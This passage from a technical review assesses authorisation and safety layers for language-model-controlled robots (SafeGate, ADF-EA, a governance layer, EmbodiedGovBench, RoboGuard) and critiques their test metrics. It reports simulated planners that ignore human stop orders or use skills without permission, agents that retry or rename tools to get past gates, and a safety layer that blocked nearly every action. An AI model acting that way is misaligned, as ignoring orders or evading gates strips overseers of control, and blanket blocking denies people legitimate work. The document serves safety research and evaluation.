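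For a robot, halting therefore has to mean starting a fallback that needs less evidence. Sometimes the robot can also continue under a cautious assumption. If the brake reading is missing, for example, it can assume the weakest plausible braking, because engineers know roughly how weak the brakes could be. This approach does not work for an unlabelled bottle, which might contain water or acid.

### SafeGate: three answers and a contract

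*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system with a third answer of this kind. SafeGate reads a spoken or written command before the robot plans anything, and authorises the command, rejects it or defers to a person.

A language model first looks for hazards. It considers the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving, and for each of these it looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, which makes twelve combinations. It also lists what it does not know. Software then matches each hazard to a template that people have written, with conditions that would prevent the harm. A fixed set of ranked rules makes the decision, and the first rule that applies wins. In slightly simplified form, they are:

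1. Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent.
2. Defer if nobody knows whether a severe hazard is preventable.
3. Defer if a hazard has no template.
4. Defer if critical information is missing, or if the model is unsure about a critical hazard.
5. Otherwise, authorise.

For an authorised command, SafeGate compiles the conditions from the templates into a contract. The contract for a command to bring hot coffee to a child might contain the following.

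- A guard is a condition that must hold before a particular action. The lid must be on before the robot lifts the cup.
- An invariant must hold throughout the task. The cup stays upright.
- An abort condition must never become true, and stops the task if it does. The lid comes off.

SafeGate checks the plan against the contract step by step in a symbolic model before the robot moves. If repeated repairs fail, it rejects the command. During the task, it checks guards before each action, invariants after each action, and abort conditions both times. If the robot carries the cup across the room in a single ten-second action, a spill in the third second may therefore go unnoticed until the action ends.

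Obi and colleagues tested the first part, up to the decision, on 230 written commands. They compared SafeGate with two language models given a safety prompt and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check robot plans against rules.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
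| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate also used GPT-4o, so comparing the first two rows shows how much its fixed rules and templates matter. GPT-4o alone asked for clarification about nearly half of the safe commands, while SafeGate accepted most of them. Neither accepted any of the 100 unsafe commands, but that result is still consistent with a true acceptance rate of up to about 3%.

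The last column is much less encouraging, with SafeGate asking for clarification on only 28.3% of the commands that called for it. Obi and colleagues do not report how many of the others it authorised and how many it rejected, although the difference matters a good deal for safety.

SafeGate also blocked all 30 simulated household tasks in a further test, but every task was hazardous, so a gate that refused everything would have done equally well. The guards, invariants and abort conditions had only a qualitative trial on a real robot. The evidence therefore mostly shows how well SafeGate judges commands, with very little on how well it supervises movement.

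The ranked rules are deterministic, but their input comes from a language model, so the rules can't account for a hazard that the model fails to list. Once SafeGate has halted, it rejects all later actions. This prevents the planner from overriding the halt, but it might also prevent the robot from putting the coffee down, so the fallback would need a separate route to the motors.

### ADF-EA: earning permission for the next action

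SafeGate bases its decision mainly on what might happen. ADF-EA, the system that keeps an interrupted action marked as unresolved, makes permission for the next action depend on evidence of what the last one achieved. Each capability of a device has a contract that lists the conditions for using it, its intended effects, the evidence that would establish those effects and the rules for recovery. A device's report that it has finished does not count as evidence. For example, a robot putting a cup in a cabinet may close the door only after an observation shows that the cup is inside.

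The system also limits the number of attempts at each operation. An agent cannot get more attempts by revising its plan or calling the same tool by another name. This prevents it from using repeated looks to get past a gate like PIER's.

Li, Liang and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any such authority. Suppose a laboratory robot tries to add a dose of a chemical to an opaque bottle, and the connection fails before any confirmation arrives. The robot's observations are the same whether or not the dose went in. Trying again may give a double dose, while never trying again may leave the bottle empty, so no rule can guarantee both a finished job and a single dose. The remedy is another sensor, such as a scale under the bottle, which would show whether the dose went in.

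The ADF-EA study compared ADF-EA with the study's own versions of two published methods, ToolGate and Verified Tool Calls, and with forwarding every request directly. The test had 17 conditions, built from three simple simulated tasks with faults such as missing or outdated evidence. The task could properly be finished in 14 of them.

| Method | Finished with adequate evidence | Actions that broke a rule |
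|---|---|---|
| ADF-EA | 14 of 14 | 0 |
| Verified Tool Calls | 12 of 14 | 14 |
| Direct forwarding | 11 of 14 | 14 |
| ToolGate | 9 of 14 | 10 |

None of the four methods blocked a legitimate request, so ADF-EA's extra rules caused no false blocks in this test. But the same people designed the system, the faults and the scoring rules, and the devices were simple switches in a simulator. The result shows that the logic works as intended, though it gives little indication of how often a real camera could supply the evidence that the contracts require.

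The proofs similarly assume that the contracts are correct, the evidence is sound, every command passes through the system, and news of any relevant change arrives before the system acts on an outdated fact. Li, Liang and colleagues leave whoever installs the system to deal with the gap between the last observation and the movement. An authority that used ADF-EA on a robot would still need short expiry times or a final check.

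### When rules conflict

Under an all-checks rule, the authority refuses every action when the checks conflict. Suppose a warehouse robot has paused in front of a fire exit to let somebody pass, and the person stops to make a phone call.

| Option | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|
| Stay in place | Do not block a fire exit |
| Drive on past the person | Keep at least 1.2 m from people |
| Back into the next aisle | Stay out of closed aisles |

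The robot will break a rule whatever it does, because standing still also has consequences. If an authority could only refuse actions, the robot would stay in front of the exit, even though nobody had decided that this was the least bad choice.

The usual remedy is to rank the rules. The authority first keeps the options that best satisfy the highest rule, then chooses among them by the next rule, and so on. If distance from people ranks first, the fire exit second and closed aisles third, the robot backs into the closed aisle. That is sensible if the site closed the aisle for cleaning, but not if a damaged rack might collapse there. A closure's rank should therefore depend on the reason for it, which the site has to enter on the map.

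Each ranked rule also needs a threshold at which it is satisfied. If the first rule were to stay as far from people as possible, the robot would block the exit to gain another centimetre. If the rule instead requires a distance of 1.2 m, the lower rules can decide between the actions that meet it.

One open question that Or lists is how to combine so many kinds of rules without making the system brittle. The worry is reasonable, since twenty rules form 190 pairs that might conflict and thirty form 435, too many for anyone to keep in mind. ADF-EA is a small example. When Li, Liang and colleagues froze its contracts and tried six new combinations of tasks, it failed at the start of one. That task required a certain fact to stay false. The fact was already false, but the system still required an action that would make it false. The three simpler methods completed all six combinations.

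SafeGate has a similar weakness, because a hazard without a template stops the task until somebody writes one. This is safe, but a home contains many unusual objects, and a tired owner may approve a careless template to get the robot moving again.

Engineers can avoid some of the complexity by merging rules. For example, separate speed limits for wet floors, heavy loads and worn brakes can become one rule about stopping distance, with braking strength as an input. For the remaining rules, engineers can use a solver to find situations in which no action passes before the robot meets one. Each situation the solver finds needs a ranking or a fallback. Engineers should repeat the search whenever somebody adds a rule, since it can conflict with an old one that has worked well for years.

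## How well do authorisation layers work in tests?

An authorisation layer can allow a bad action or block a good one, and a test has to count both mistakes. Task success, the usual score for a robot model, does not count either one. A robot that reaches its pallet by driving through a closed aisle passes, while one that correctly refuses to enter the aisle fails.

### Four measures

Or proposes four measures. An evaluator labels each proposed action in a test as valid or invalid, then compares the labels with the authority's decisions.

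- The unsafe-action intervention rate is the share of invalid actions in which the authority intervened.
- The false block rate is the share of valid actions in which it intervened.
- The pre-commit intervention rate is the share of invalid actions in which it intervened before it was too late to withhold the command.
- The residual violation score is the average amount by which the resulting actions still break the constraints.

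The table shows ten invented proposals.

| Proposal | Valid? | Decision | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive down an aisle with a crate in it | No | Block | Yes |
| Drive at 1.2 m/s with 0.8 m of clear floor | No | Modify to 1.1 m/s | Yes |
| Enter a closed zone | No | Fallback: stop and replan | Yes |
| Swing the arm towards a person | No | Block | 50 ms late |
| Hold a 6 kg box with a 55 Nm shoulder | No | Authorise | |
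| Pass a parked cart with room to spare | Yes | Fallback: stop and scan again | Yes |
| Four ordinary moves | Yes | Authorise | |

Or's formulas count "modify", "block" and "escalate" as interventions but leave out "fallback", although the same review lists it as one of the five possible decisions. The published formulas therefore give an intervention rate of 3 in 5, a pre-commit rate of 2 in 5 and no false blocks. But stopping at the closed zone prevented an invalid action, and stopping beside the cart interrupted a valid one. Including "fallback" raises the rates to 4 in 5, 3 in 5 and 1 in 5. The omission is probably an oversight, but it means that an authority that answered every proposal with a fallback would score zero on all three published measures, even though the robot would never do anything its model proposed.

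The intervention rate also counts the second row as a success, although the correction was too small. At 1.1 m/s the robot needs 0.85 m to stop, about 7% more than it has. Holding the 6 kg box takes 59 Nm, also about 7% more than the shoulder can supply. If the test checks five constraints per action, the residual violation score is (0.07 + 0.07)/(10 × 5), or about 0.003.

That number is hard to interpret because every harmless event lowers it. Another thousand ordinary moves would reduce it to about 0.00003, even with the same two violations. A team should therefore also report the largest violation of each constraint. The team should calculate the score from the robot's actual movement, because otherwise a block that came too late would look like a perfect stop.

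### Why most interventions may be mistaken

Invalid proposals may be rare in ordinary work, and then even an accurate authority will mostly interrupt valid actions. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is invalid, and the authority catches 99% of invalid actions and wrongly blocks 1% of valid ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, 100 are invalid and it catches 99 of them. It also blocks 999 of the 99,900 valid ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 interventions, or 9%, are warranted. In general,

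share warranted = pd / (pd + (1 − p)b)

where p is the share of proposals that are invalid, d the share of those that the authority catches, and b the false block rate.

If the robot proposes an action chunk every half second, it makes 57,600 proposals in an eight-hour shift. The authority would wrongly interrupt it about once every 50 seconds and miss roughly one invalid action every two shifts. Catching every invalid action would raise the share of interruptions that are warranted to only 9.1%, but cutting the false-block rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%.

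Whether 9% is acceptable depends on how disruptive each intervention is. Slowing down for half a second disrupts little. Asking a person more than 600 times a shift would not work, because the person would probably start approving requests without reading them.

Test sets usually hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of invalid actions than ordinary work does. If half the proposed actions were invalid, 99% of the same authority's interventions would be warranted. Testers therefore have to report the false block rate separately, and site operators have to estimate how often their own robots propose invalid actions.

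### A governance layer in simulation

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* tests its runtime governance layer on exactly such a balanced set. The agent in this design requests packaged skills, such as grasping, instead of sending motor commands. Each skill comes with a description of its preconditions, permissions, risk and how to undo it. The layer has six parts:

1. Capability admission checks that the skill exists and that the agent may use it here.
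2. A policy guard checks details such as force and speed, and can allow, modify, deny or escalate the request.
3. An execution watcher monitors the motion.
4. A recovery manager chooses between options such as a retry, a return to an earlier safe state and a request for help.
5. A human override interface lets a person approve, interrupt or take over.
6. An audit layer records the decisions.

Four environment profiles change the rules without changing the agent: a relaxed simulation, a restricted real robot, a workspace shared with people, and a test with extra logging. All the experiments simulated an arm on a mobile base, so the "real robot" profile is only a set of rules.

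Half of the trials contained an unauthorised request. In the others, the researchers introduced problems during the motion, such as too much force or a person coming too close. They compared the layer with five alternatives. Two imitate published systems: AutoRT, which uses a language model to screen tasks against a "robot constitution", and RoboGuard, which checks plans in two stages.

| Method | Unauthorised requests stopped | Violations during motion detected | Recovered after a failure |
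|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0% | 0% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before the action | 59.5% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style | 96.2% | 0% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style | 96.2% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Full layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 90.7% |

The last three methods block the same share of requests because they use the same admission and policy checks. In 1,000 trials, those checks blocked 490 of 507 unauthorised requests and none of the 493 authorised ones. This is a good result, but the actual rate of false blocks could still be up to 0.6%. At that rate, if one request in 1,000 were unauthorised, only about 14% of blocks would be justified. The simulation also used a clear distinction between permitted and forbidden requests, and according to the paper, false blocks are expected where the distinction is less clear.

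The 61.3% in the second column mostly reflects detection rates that the researchers chose for the simulation. They set the watcher's probability of detecting each violation at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the profile. The average is 0.6, so the result is very little evidence of how well a real watcher would do. The methods that score zero in that column do so because they have no watcher.

The paper addresses this circularity by varying the probability from 0 to 1, which raises detection from 0% to 96.4%. According to the paper, a more sensitive watcher would also raise more false alarms. The sweep doesn't count these, so on its figures alone the highest setting would always be the best.

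According to the paper, the layer reduces "unsafe continuation" from 100% to 22.2%. But the watcher missed 38.7% of violations, so another 16.5% of violations went undetected without counting as unsafe. Most of these were probably people coming too close to the robot. Such incursions made up a sixth of the injected violations, and three of the four profiles, including the one for real robots, ignore them by design. That would account for 12.5 of the 16.5 points. Overall, the watcher detected only 24.8% of these incursions, the lowest rate for any type of violation, even though they are arguably the most important type.

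Recovery looks better with an authorisation layer, at 90.7% compared with 58.0% for checks inside each skill. But returning to an earlier safe state worked only 53.3% of the time. Some skills have nothing to undo, and the simulation gave the others a success rate of 88 to 92% per attempt. It is unknown how often a real arm could back out of a failed grasp.

The design also does not fit every robot. According to the paper, a model that turns images straight into continuous motion makes no separate skill requests for the layer to check. Its developers would have to restructure it or limit its movements directly.

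### EmbodiedGovBench

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, score robots on how well they stay within rules as well as on finished tasks. The same team designed the governance layer just described. Their benchmark covers seven abilities:

- using only permitted skills;
- noticing when conditions change;
- recovering safely from failures;
- keeping to the rules in a new setting;
- coping with software upgrades;
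- responding to human orders;
- leaving a complete record.

In one worked example, a robot has to fetch a mug and may open a cabinet only with a supervisor's approval. One planner opens the cabinet without asking and finds the mug. Another asks, waits 1.2 seconds for approval, and does the same. Both complete the task, but the first uses a skill without permission. Software detects this by comparing the robot's log with an answer key built from a table of permissions and the changes injected into the scenario.

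The test compared four planners in 125 scenarios set in simulated homes, 25 in each of five groups. In about a fifth of the scenarios, no action could satisfy every rule. One planner imitates SayCan, which picks actions by how feasible they seem, and another imitates Code as Policies, which writes programs to control the robot. The other two are the same simple planner with and without a governance filter. The researchers did not test rules carried over to a new setting, or fleets of robots.

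| Planner | Tasks completed | Permitted skills | Recovery | Upgrades | Accountability | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 89.6% | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Simple, with filter | 69.6% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| SayCan-style | 89.6% | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Code-writing | 88.0% | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The three planners without a filter complete almost the same share of tasks but differ widely on the other scores. This supports the benchmark's main argument that task success alone is a poor measure of whether a robot keeps to its rules.

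The filter reduced completed tasks from 112 to 87. Of the 25 lost tasks, 12 were in the group where a person tells the robot to stop or change what it is doing. The simple planner ignored the order in all 25 tasks in that group and completed every one. Some of the drop is therefore due to the robot obeying orders, and a fairer test would not count a task as successful if the robot had been told to abandon it.

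The recovery score does not distinguish between the planners. Even blind retrying earned nearly full marks, and Qin and colleagues accept that these scenarios were too easy. The overall score averages the recovery score with three others, so every planner gets almost a quarter of the total marks from these easy scenarios. Averaging also lets other scores make up for a failure, so the SayCan-style planner scored 0.72 overall despite ignoring every human order. Averaging an authority's checks has the same problem.

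Qin and colleagues wrote the filter, the permissions and the scoring rules themselves, and their versions of SayCan and Code as Policies are simplified. They state that they have not shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents in real use.

### RoboGuard and later measurements

In the best-known earlier result, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out under adversarial instructions from 92% to below 2.5%, as Or reports. Robots clearly need some such check, since even the most cautious planner tested on SafeAgentBench rejected only 10% of hazardous tasks, according to *Harnessing Embodied Agents*.

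Later tests give very different figures for RoboGuard. When Obi and colleagues compared it with SafeGate, RoboGuard accepted 39% of unsafe commands. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* tested a reconstruction of RoboGuard that let through only about 4% of unauthorised requests, but this version checked structured requests instead of plans in ordinary language.

These results do not necessarily contradict one another, because the tests used different commands, rules and definitions of "unsafe". A figure such as 2.5% describes a guardrail's performance on one set of commands, so a site that wants to rely on it would have to repeat the test with its own rules and the commands its robots receive. None of the three figures measures whether the guardrail would detect an outdated map or a worn brake.

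### When the software does less than the design

A test can evaluate a design only if the tested software implements it. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) checked whether their robot system's software implemented its design and found large gaps. They first published the paper in April 2026 and have since revised and retitled it.

| Function | Design | Released software |
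|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Time limits, error handling, and then a retry, another skill or a safe abort | None of these; the software simply calls the skill |
| Record | Plan step, skill version, states before and after, duration and interventions | Type of intervention and step number |
| Screening | Every action passes through the safety layer | The layer never ran during training |

An investigator trying to reconstruct a failure would have less information than the design suggests. The released record would show that the layer intervened at step 212, for example, but not where the arm was or what information the layer had. The last row also shows a case where an assumption behind a proof in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* did not hold. The proof that no request can bypass the checks assumes that the software has only one route to the motors, but the training code here used an unchecked route.

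On five of six simulated tasks, the safety layer removed 98 to 100% of the violations that occurred without it, but it did so mainly by stopping the robot. The robot completed no tasks with the layer on. Whenever the arm was in or near a forbidden zone placed in the middle of the workspace, the layer replaced its whole command with zeros. This happened on 75 to 100% of steps, depending on the task.

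The layer's effect on completed tasks is hard to measure because the robot hardly ever succeeded without it either. Without the layer, the robot succeeded at only one task, in one episode out of fifty (2%). The number of discarded commands is much stronger evidence that the layer was unusable.

The original evaluation missed this because it counted violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not completed tasks. Measuring Or's false block rate would have exposed the problem at once. Qin and colleagues also suggest checking that the layer allows a movement known to be good. A second simple test would compare the arm position the layer receives with the one the simulator reports. In the original software, the layer received no position and assumed the arm was at the centre of the forbidden zone.

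The sixth task used two arms, but the layer monitored just one. It removed only 34.9% of violations, leaving 3,973.

The researchers deserve credit for publishing these faults. Other projects may have similar gaps that nobody has looked for, so a paper's description of a fallback or an audit record is weak evidence that the software has one.

### What the tests leave out

None of the experiments in these three papers used a real robot. Researchers have tried individual safety filters on real arms, as in the sponge and drawer tasks, but a filter is only one part of an authority. Simulation also leaves out some of the hardest problems. The researchers know which actions are invalid because they injected the faults themselves, whereas people at a real site have to work this out from incomplete records.

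The tests also mostly introduced one fault at a time. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* never combined an unauthorised request with a problem during the motion. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, about 30% of the scenarios on changing conditions and on recovery had a second fault, but of the same general kind as the first. A more demanding test would combine an outdated map, worn brakes and a fallback that depends on those brakes. Each might be tolerable alone, but together they could leave the robot with no safe option.

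Late decisions get little attention. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* reports that its checks before an action take less than a microsecond, and estimates that messages between programs on a real robot would add 100 to 500 microseconds per call. These figures leave out the time needed to produce the data the rules use. Recognising a person in a camera image or checking an arm's path for collisions takes far longer. A useful test would inject a fault at a known time and measure whether the refusal arrived before the robot had to commit to the action. The frozen wrist camera would be a good fault to try, since the robot's commands still looked normal for the first second.

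The tests also provide little evidence about whether fallbacks are safe. Or lists unsafe fallbacks among the failures that a test should include, but gives no formula for measuring them. One simple measure would be the share of fallbacks that broke a constraint. The scenarios would need to include situations where stopping is dangerous, such as when the robot is in front of a fire exit or holding a heavy load in the air, because a test that counts every stop as a success would have passed the safety layer that froze the arm.

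Rare events are hard to test for. To show with 95% confidence that an authority misses fewer than one invalid action in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 invalid proposals with no misses. If only one proposal in 1,000 is invalid, collecting that many takes three million proposals, or 52 shifts for the robot that makes two a second. Injecting faults is much quicker, but it covers only the faults that somebody has thought of.

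### What would count against a separate layer?

According to Or, the case for a separate authority would be weaker if models or controllers routinely came with the necessary functions built in: certified descriptions of their actions, reliable evidence about the state, constraints that engineers can combine formally, and decisions that others can audit. The checks would still exist, but a separate layer would mostly repeat them.

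The results so far don't show that a single existing method, such as a safety filter, is enough on its own across different robots, vehicles, drones and sites. Even AEGIS still allowed many collisions.

Or adds that the case would be stronger if tests repeatedly showed that plausible proposals benefit from external checks. This makes the standards uneven, because a single method has to work almost everywhere to count against the layer, while almost any useful external check counts in its favour. If a depth camera prevents collisions, that shows the camera is useful, but not that a robot needs seven kinds of evidence combined in one authority.

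A fairer experiment would test a full authority and the best single filter on the same robot, with the same sensors and the same faults. It would set both to the same false block rate and compare the silent failures that remained. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* comes closest, but none of the five alternatives it tests is a modern safety filter. On a simple site with one type of robot and few rules, the filter might well match the full authority, even if it did worse across the whole range of machines that Or has in mind.
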